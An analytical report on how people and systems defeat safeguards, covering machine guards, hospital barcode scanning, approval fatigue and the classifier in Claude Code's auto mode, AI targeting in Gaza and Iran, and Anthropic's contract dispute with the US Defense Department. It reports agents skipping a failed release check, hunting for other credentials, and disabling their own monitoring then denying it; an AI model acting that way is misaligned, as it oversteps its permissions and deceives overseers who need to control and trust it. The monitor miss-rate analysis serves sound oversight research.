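*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a newer survey published by DGUV in 2024, comes closer to a comparison. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people answered a five-minute questionnaire. Most were safety professionals reached through trade fairs, journals and social media. A quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypass. In firms where managers tolerated bypassing, 36.8 percent of respondents reported an accident, compared with 17.9 percent where managers did not. DGUV calls these accident rates, but it asked only whether such an accident had ever happened. Respondents who know the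 shop floor well are also more likely to have heard of both accidents and managers tolerating bypassing.

*GERMANY* (2022), a news item from EUROGIP, a French organization that follows occupational risks, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassed guards and cites the same survey, but DGUV's published results contain no such total.

The respondents estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had a bypassed safeguard, 10 percent permanently. In wood and metalworking, the sector closest to the 2006 sample, they estimated 39.6 percent. That suggests no progress in 16 years, but 57.3 percent of all respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade. Both could be true, because a machine with four guards counts as bypassed if just one of them is, so a figure for machines will tend to be higher than a figure for devices.

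### A door that had to be open and shut

Apfeld and colleagues describe a computer-controlled milling machine, built in 2001, that a firm used to finish large molds to within a hundredth of a millimeter. Before cutting, the operator had to guide the tool by hand to the zero point, from which the program takes all its measurements. This point was inside a hollow in the mold, where the operator could not see it well enough through the window in the door. With the door open, the machine's setup mode limited the tool to 50 revolutions per minute, but the tool had to turn at 5,000 or more to avoid being ruined when it touched the metal.

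Finding the zero point required an open door and a fast tool, but the machine allowed only one at a time, so someone left a spare actuator in the switch permanently. This also removed the protection for the rest of the roughly five hours that each mold took, when the door could have been shut.

Designers can find such conflicts before they build anything by following ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards. ISO (2007), an amendment to the first edition, noted that alternative modes of operation can remove the temptation to defeat an interlock. According to the sensor manufacturer SICK, the 2013 edition added an evaluation of people's motivation to defeat interlocks. A later draft, ISO (2021), includes a clause on designs that minimize that motivation.

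*Stop manipulation*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, sets out the procedure. For each of the machine's operating modes, such as automatic running, setup and test runs, the designer rates the benefit to an operator of working without the guard as none, minor or substantial. If there is a benefit, the designer tries to remove or reduce it by changing the design or adding an operating mode. Further measures make the guard harder to bypass, such as welding or gluing the switch in place.

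For the milling machine, automatic cutting would get the mark "none", since flying chips and coolant hide the work even when the door is open. Setup would get "substantial", because the operator had no other practical way to find the zero point. If a designer had skipped the assessment and welded the switch in place, the machine could not have done this job. Apfeld and colleagues expected that as long as people can run a machine only by bypassing its guards, obstacles will only change how they bypass them.

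None of the remedies for this machine was free of drawbacks:

- An automatic probe could have found the zero point with the door shut, but writing a separate program for each one-off mold would have cost too much, and the probe might not have been accurate enough.
- A camera inside the machine would get dirty and would not show depth.
- A special setup mode would let the machine move at reduced speed with the door open, but only while the operator held down an enabling switch. It required a new control system, which the firm should have ordered with the machine. For this tool, "reduced speed" would also have had to mean at least 5,000 revolutions per minute.
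- A "process observation" mode works without the enabling switch. The firm liked this one best, but it is more dangerous, and the insurers allowed it only where nothing else would do.

Operators can't hold an enabling switch during some jobs. For example, to smooth a part on a lathe with an emery board, they need both hands and a lathe speed of more than 1,000 revolutions per minute.

The process observation mode legally gives the operator almost everything that a bypass would. Apfeld and colleagues found that people often misused it, and they warned that without training and discipline it soon becomes the only mode anyone uses. An assessment of incentives therefore has to cover this mode as well as the guard.

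### Barcodes on the door frame

In many hospitals, a nurse who gives a medicine scans the barcodes on its package and the patient's wristband. A computer compares them with the order and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose, route or time is wrong. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied how staff at five American hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006 (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008). They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and took part in one hospital's formal analysis of what could go wrong. They also examined a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

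The researchers identified 15 types of workaround in hospitals that use barcodes to check drugs and patients. In seven, staff left out a step, for example by giving a drug without scanning it. In one, they took steps in the wrong order, recording a dose before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, they did something the procedure did not allow. For example, nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, carts and the scanner itself, or wore several as bangles on a sleeve. When a nurse scans a copy, the computer records that the nurse is with the right patient, even if the patient is elsewhere.

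The researchers also listed 31 probable causes, of which 12 were organizational and 11 technical. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and batteries died. Some computer carts were too big to fit through the door of the patient's room, so nurses scanned the medicine in the hallway and could not see warnings on the screen from the bedside. On some packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

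According to the logs, nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of medicines and 4.2 percent of patient checks, meaning they recorded a dose without a confirming scan. Some overrides were unavoidable because a drug without a barcode cannot be scanned. But a nurse who scans a copy of a barcode on the door frame leaves no override in the log, since the computer has received a valid code. The logs are therefore a poor measure of how often staff defeated the check.

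Observers on the wards see many more workarounds. The 2025 review *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* reports that Van der Veen and colleagues watched 272 nurses give 5,793 doses and saw at least one workaround in 62.7 percent of the doses. The data come from four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016, according to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*. The observers disguised their purpose, so the nurses had less reason to behave better than usual. They defined a workaround broadly, as any informal temporary practice for handling exceptions to the normal procedure, so the figure includes lapses much smaller than a barcode on a door frame.

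More recent work suggests that the habit persists. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarizes a study by Mulac and colleagues, who found departures from policy in more than half of their observations. The newsletter's writer recalls that the first nurse he watched using a new barcode system used a label copied from the ordering system because the one on the medicine was smudged. In the 2025 study *"I know I shouldn't but …" the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, nurses left the computer in the corridor and memorized the medicines they were about to give.

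### Impossible tasks, false alarms and haste

To separate bad design from haste, it helps to ask whether a careful worker with plenty of time could have done the task with the safeguard on. For the German machines, the answer was often no. Operators had bypassed 100 of the 202 machines for automatic running, and 60 of those had no safe way to make the manual adjustments that the work required. Of the 82 machines bypassed for setup and other special tasks, 63 had none. (Elsewhere Apfeld and colleagues give 30 to 40 percent, apparently because they divide by all 202 machines.)

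On the remaining 40 machines in automatic running and 19 in special tasks, people bypassed the guard even though a safe way to work existed. The guard often slowed them down or blocked their view, so design still played a part, but they could have done the work with the guard in place. The plainest sign of convenience is that in 69 percent of cases, people who had bypassed a guard for a particular task did not restore it for automatic running, although nearly all the bypasses were quick to undo.

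Equipment seems even more to blame in the hospital logs. Of about 31,800 medication overrides, nurses attributed some 24,600 to unspecified scanning failures, about 5,000 to missing or unreadable barcodes, and only 35 to the normal procedure being slower or more difficult. That last figure is not a believable measure of haste, because nurses entered the reasons themselves, and "it wouldn't scan" is easier to tell an employer than "I was in a hurry". But the observers saw nurses save trips by carrying several patients' medicines at once, already scanned.

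False alarms are a different kind of design fault, in which the task remains possible but the safeguard flags correct work as an error. A doctor might order 40 milligrams of a drug and the pharmacy send two 20-milligram tablets. The scanner would reject these because they didn't match the expected single 40-milligram tablet. A nurse giving 4 milligrams from a 10-milligram syringe had to override an overdose alarm or correct the record. Scanners beeped for both correct and incorrect scans, and nurses confused the beeps or ignored them. Some muted the sound to avoid disturbing patients, which also silenced the true warnings.

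The figures from Koppel and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how rarely a scanning problem meant danger. In December 2005, nurses at the four hospitals overrode the system about 37,800 times, counting both medicines and patients. In the year from June 2006, they apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts, or about 2,000 a month. That is about 19 overrides for every mistake the system seems to have caught. Many of the overrides involved no alarm, only a barcode that would not scan. Still, a nurse who assumed the equipment was at fault would usually have been right, which makes the occasional true warning easy to dismiss. The 2,000 mistakes caught each month are also the study's best argument for keeping the scanners.

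Stricter rules can make bypassing more common if designers respond to them badly. Apfeld and colleagues found more bypassing on machines built since 1995, when European safety requirements for new machinery became binding. They conjectured that manufacturers, unsure how to comply, had enclosed their machines, and that operators then had to get past the enclosures. Newer machines may also have had more interlocks to bypass.

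### What redesign achieved

Few researchers have measured the effect of a redesign. The clearest result comes from a hospital that began using a machine to dispense medicines in single doses, each with a barcode. This addresses the problem of packages that nurses could not scan. According to *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration*, the share of doses with an error fell from 19.5 to 15.8 percent, and the share with a potentially harmful error from 3.0 to 0.3 percent.

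Staff still did not follow the scanning procedure fully, and their satisfaction with the system did not change. After the redesign, 13.0 percent of scanned doses had an error, compared with 19.5 percent of unscanned doses, the same figure as before the hospital changed anything. All the potentially harmful errors were in unscanned doses. These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group, and the unscanned medicines may have been harder to give correctly.

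Grailey, Brazier and Franklin (2024), in *Raising the barcode*, tried to change behavior instead of equipment by giving nurses on five wards feedback on their use of the scanners. Scanning increased for six weeks, then leveled off for the remaining 12. Feedback can evidently help, but it does not fix broken printers or torn labels. Koppel and colleagues thought that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. They report that their hospitals reduced several workarounds by changing equipment and rules, but do not say by how much.

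The evidence for factories is only indirect. In the newer German survey, 45.4 percent of respondents said people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards such as interlocked doors, compared with 14.9 percent for light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and similar devices. DGUV explains that people find these devices less of a hindrance, since a light barrier does nothing until someone reaches into the danger zone. These devices are also harder to defeat with a screwdriver, and the survey cannot separate the two effects. Light barriers cannot replace every door, because a door also stops flying metal.

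### Why launch controls give less feedback

Factories and hospitals have many small accidents that someone can learn from. The insurers began their study because inspectors kept reporting serious injuries on bypassed machines. A single worker learns much less, and often the wrong thing. Inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger from the bypasses they saw at 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues describe how "nothing happened a thousand times" turns into "nothing ever happens". The insurers could correct this impression because they saw thousands of firms.

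Launch controls have no comparable record of failures, because no unauthorized launch has ever occurred. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of one was 1 in 1,000 while crews could enable their missiles without an outside code, and 1 in 10,000 with a working lock. Fifteen years without an unauthorized launch would then be 98.5 percent likely without the lock and 99.9 percent likely with it. The actual record fits both cases almost equally well, so SAC and the secretary of defense could never have learned from it whether the missing lock mattered.

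SAC could test a lock's equipment, but it also had no way to learn from experience whether the lock would cause the delay it feared most, one during a war. A nurse finds out within a shift whether the scanner works and how much time it adds. The German operators bypassed guards that hindered their daily work, whereas a lock on Minuteman would hardly have affected a launch officer's ordinary shift.

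The German and hospital percentages therefore cannot serve as estimates for nuclear forces. The safeguards also differ in purpose, since a launch lock has to stop people who are trying to get past it, while a machine guard protects operators who want to avoid injury and can still take care after bypassing it.

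## Human approval of AI agents' actions and of AI-selected targets

An AI safeguard is a limit on what an AI system may do or on what people may use it for. Five kinds are common:

- Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help in building a weapon.
- An approval step makes the system wait until a person agrees to an action.
- A monitor is a person or a second program that watches the system and raises an alarm or blocks an action.
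- A stop control lets someone halt the system while it is working.
- A contract term forbids a customer certain uses, such as the military ones over which the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out in 2026.

An approval step can lose its effect without anyone tampering with it. The waiters had to wedge the kitchen door open, and the German machine operators had to find a spare actuator. But someone who approves everything without reading it has still followed the procedure, and each action will be recorded as approved by a human.

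### Approving commands in Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Some commands can delete files or send them to outsiders, so by default Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Users, like Strategic Air Command, are both overseers and operators. They decide what the agent may do, but they also have software to finish, and every request for approval delays them.

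Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives a figure of 97 percent. Refusals therefore fell from 7 to 3 in 100, although Anthropic doesn't state the period for either figure and may have counted differently.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Anthropic tested whether users notice a dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it.

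The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which should have made them more careful than usual. But they were working in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic was also using the result to justify replacing the requests. Engineers working on their own company's systems probably catch more than 13.6 percent, but they would have to catch several times as many to reach even half.

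Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later group may also have included more people who click quickly, since they reach their fiftieth request sooner.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants the job done another way, so this rate does not measure the same thing as the 3 percent for commands. Still, it suggests that people read what they are asked to approve when they care about the subject.

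Many users had arranged to skip the requests. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. Anthropic had built these options into the product, much as some German manufacturers supplied machines with a key for bypassing the guard.

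### Delegation or inattention

Turning off approval requests can also be a sensible decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

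This arrangement suits software because users can run a program to see whether it works and can undo most changes to its code. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Between August and December 2025, interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

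The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The two increases are hard to compare because Anthropic counted automatic approval by session and interruptions by turn. Users interrupted to supply technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. None of the five most common reasons clearly concerns danger. Someone who interrupts mainly to get the job done may well overlook a command that does the job in a risky way.

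The study is also limited because it covers one company's products and relied on Claude, Anthropic's own model, for much of the classifying. People who disliked the agent presumably stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the later figures even if no individual user's behavior had changed.

People also supervised complex work less often. By Claude's estimate, a person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

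Anthropic advises against rules that would make a person approve every action, because it says they would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but its later experiment with testers supports the advice, since such a rule would have required people to make 1,053 decisions and stopped 143 dangerous commands.

### An automatic check in place of most requests

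On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those in its project folder. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks actions that could do more damage. It first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then reviews flagged actions more slowly. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program resumes asking the user for approval.

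The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not influence the classifier to make a bad decision. Auto mode also suspends the broadest rules that users had written to avoid approval prompts, because those rules would have let commands skip the classifier too.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up some work without meaning that it could overwrite the project's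 history.

The August comparison with human reviewers is more favorable to the classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It caught 800 that testers had approved, while testers caught only six that it had allowed. About one dangerous command in ten would have gotten past both.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. An AI model graded the harm.

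These comparisons are with people who click through requests. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode's imperfect checks because constant requests were pushing its engineers toward turning off checks entirely.

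### When the agent is the operator

Like the nurse or the machine operator, an AI agent that carries out a task day to day can treat a safeguard as an obstacle. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent's command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials it could use. Anthropic calls this behavior "overeager", meaning that the agent was trying to do what the user wanted but went past what the user had allowed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

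Overseers therefore have two reasons to keep some control outside the agent's reach. A tired user may approve a harmful command, and an agent may produce one to get around a safeguard. A classifier helps with both problems if the agent cannot influence its decisions or switch it off.

### How more alerts leave less time for each

A reviewer with fixed working hours has less time for each alert as the number of alerts grows. In an invented example, an officer has one hour a day to review alerts from an AI system, and a proper check takes three minutes.

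| Alerts per day | Time for each | Share that could get a proper check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 100 percent |
| 60 | 1 minute | 33 percent |
| 180 | 20 seconds | 11 percent |
| 720 | 5 seconds | 3 percent |

If one alert in ten is wrong, 180 alerts contain 18 errors. An officer who checks 20 of them properly, at three minutes each, and approves the rest will find about two errors. An officer who instead spends 20 seconds on every alert will find only the errors that someone can spot in 20 seconds. Nine officers could give every alert three minutes in the same time, but buyers often choose the system partly to save staff.

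### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers described a very short human review of AI-selected targets in *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call. They said the Lavender software rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as potential targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate review of the expected harm to civilians still had to follow.

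According to these officers, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand about two weeks into the war and found 90 percent of them correct. It then stopped requiring staff to look at the underlying intelligence. The remaining check could not protect a man the software had marked by mistake, for example because a militant had given him a phone. The 90 percent figure also applied only to the rating threshold in use when the army took its sample. One officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, where mistakes were presumably more common.

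Lack of time does not fully explain why the officer spent only 20 seconds per target, since even 90 targets would have taken him just half an hour at that rate. His superiors had apparently decided that junior militants did not merit a longer check. Another officer defended this, saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target. The first officer also said that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair point about human judgment in wartime, but it supports adding the software to a proper review rather than replacing the review.

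The Israeli military rejected the account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

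The last point is compatible with what the officers said, because a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure to produce targets spend 20 seconds on it. This was a workaround if their commanders did not know, but if the army had approved the short check, as the officers said, the overseer itself had given up most of the safeguard. The denial that any software predicted who was a terrorist is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants.

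RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defense institute, concluded that nobody could fully judge the disputed reports without access to the Israeli systems. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. These flaws would make a short review more dangerous whether or not the tools were AI.

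### Maven and the school in Minab

Most of what has become public since then concerns the United States. The Maven Smart System, the Defense Department's main software for finding targets, puts a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. The user can then check the label, compare the available weapons and order a strike on the same screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have struck before.

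That is about one target every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams work at once and planners choose some targets long in advance.

CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor because people still validate the AI's labels, but it gives no error rates. It quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of the program that produced Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Software that gathers the data could let them handle many more targets and still think about each one for as long as before. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that accurate AI had not been enough, and that the real advance was building the technology around how people make decisions under pressure.

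The staffing figures suggest that Maven reduced the labor spent on analysis as well as on gathering information. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. If the older cell's staff spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, the share Cukor gave, they did as much of it as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people could do at most a third of that, so either the software took over some of the analysis or each target got less of it. This is a rough calculation, since Cukor was not describing that particular cell.

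On February 28, 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed scores of children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary assessment by Central Command, which ran the operation, that the school was on an AI-generated target list that humans had not adequately supervised. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology.

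Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, from March 2026, gives a different origin for the target. Based on interviews with former military leaders, it reports that the compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine that list, and reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The former leaders were describing usual practice, so their account does not establish that anyone carried out those reviews properly for Minab.

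People had chances to catch the mistake, wherever the target came from. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note saying that the building was a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a July CNN report in which three sources said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, everyone who approved the target afterward was relying on the same outdated information. Adding more reviewers would have helped little, because their errors would not have been independent. The Fletcher Committee had the same doubt about pairs of launch officers in 1961.

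The official investigation may show how much the AI contributed. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of its report in April but that Central Command then held on to it.

Shabibi (2026) examined the US military's early use of AI targeting in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI targeting, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. The rise may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or kind of strikes.

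In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Several bills before Congress that year proposed safeguards, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In June, the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the armed services committees to write human control of lethal decisions into the annual defense bill. It quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had told Air Force cadets that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. A law that required only a human decision would allow one made in 20 seconds, so its effect would depend on whether it also said what the person must check.

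### Nuclear decisions

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out such a decision. Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

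Minuteman crews meet the congressional standard when they authenticate an order and turn their keys. The president's decision is harder to protect with a rule about who decides. In a surprise attack from submarines, the president would have only minutes to decide and would have to rely on reports from the warning system and the officers using it. If AI software had sorted the sensor data and wrongly labeled something an attack, the president would still decide, but with almost no time to question the label. The 2022 review covers this danger in principle because it extends to actions that inform the decision, but it sets no minimum time and requires no particular check.

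The unlock code and the second launch vote would not catch such a mistake, because the order would be genuine.

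## The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop the last two contractual limits on the department's use of Anthropic's AI. Anthropic refused, and the department labeled the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since ruled on the department's actions, one for Anthropic and one for the department.

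Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. She relied on emails, memoranda and sworn statements, and treated most of the events as undisputed.

### The two exclusions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself might pick out a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a weapon.

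The exclusions were not a problem for the department at first. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That fall, the two sides began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

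OpenAI, Google and xAI therefore faced the same demand. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns. This suggests that they accepted the clause, but Lin's order does not give any competitor's terms. OpenAI announced a deal at about the time the department broke with Anthropic, and had reportedly agreed with the department on a "safety layer". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the layer "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. He was talking about a rival, but if the layer exists, a supplier can apparently accept the department's clause and still keep some technical limit.

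### Contract terms, refusals, filters and staff

A supplier has several ways to limit a customer, and they differ in how easily the customer can get rid of them.

| Kind of limit | What Anthropic had in Claude Gov | Could the department remove it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The two exclusions, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means | Not lawfully, but it could ignore them |
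| Trained refusal | Training that shapes which requests the model declines | No, it would need a newly trained model or another supplier |
| Separate filter | Software that scored the risk of each prompt but could not block anything | Yes, if it controls the filter; no, if the supplier does |
| Supplier's staff | No access to the model once the department had installed it | Only if the staff hold no technical control |

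In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The CDC could not fix this itself, so Anthropic worked with the government and its partners until the model suited the agency's mission. Nobody at the CDC seems to have thought the refusals were malicious.

Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov. It could not read the department's prompts, see the risk scores, or change or shut down an installed model. A new version had to pass tests by the department and its cloud providers before it replaced the old one. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably never have known.

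The limits in dispute were therefore the easiest kind to disregard. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception. This might have given Anthropic a larger role, and Michael later described it as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

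If Michael's account is right, the arrangement was bad. A commander under fire would have had to call someone outside the chain of command, and the armed services had resisted coded locks partly because they feared that kind of delay. But the call would have been only a contractual duty, with no technical lock to enforce it. A commander who could not get through could have gone ahead anyway and left any legal dispute for later.

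### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company from defense work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since using the Act would mean treating as essential a company he had also threatened to exclude as too dangerous to use.

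Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Both men gave the department about six months to phase out Claude.

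Michael finished a four-page risk assessment on March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also objected to the company's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and its leadership's questioning of the use of Claude in an operation. The last objection referred to an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

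Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The government later described a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. Contractors could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told them not to. This permission is strange if the department feared sabotage, because a sabotaged model could put flaws into the software it wrote.

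### One ruling for each side

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and they had to be challenged in different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Lin heard the challenge to one designation, along with the challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. She suspended that designation and the announcements on March 26 and ruled against them in August.

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation did not fit the law behind it, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. In her reading, Congress meant covert acts, not a company's open insistence on a contract term. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to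 bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

By then, the government had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the department tests each version and decides when to install it, and that many software suppliers could in theory hide something in an update. She did not require the department to buy Claude or accept the exclusions.

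The other designation rested on a 2018 law with a wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, so the supplier need not be an adversary. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend this designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war.

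The same court upheld the designation on September 25, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas gave three main reasons:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude.
- On more than one occasion, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform.

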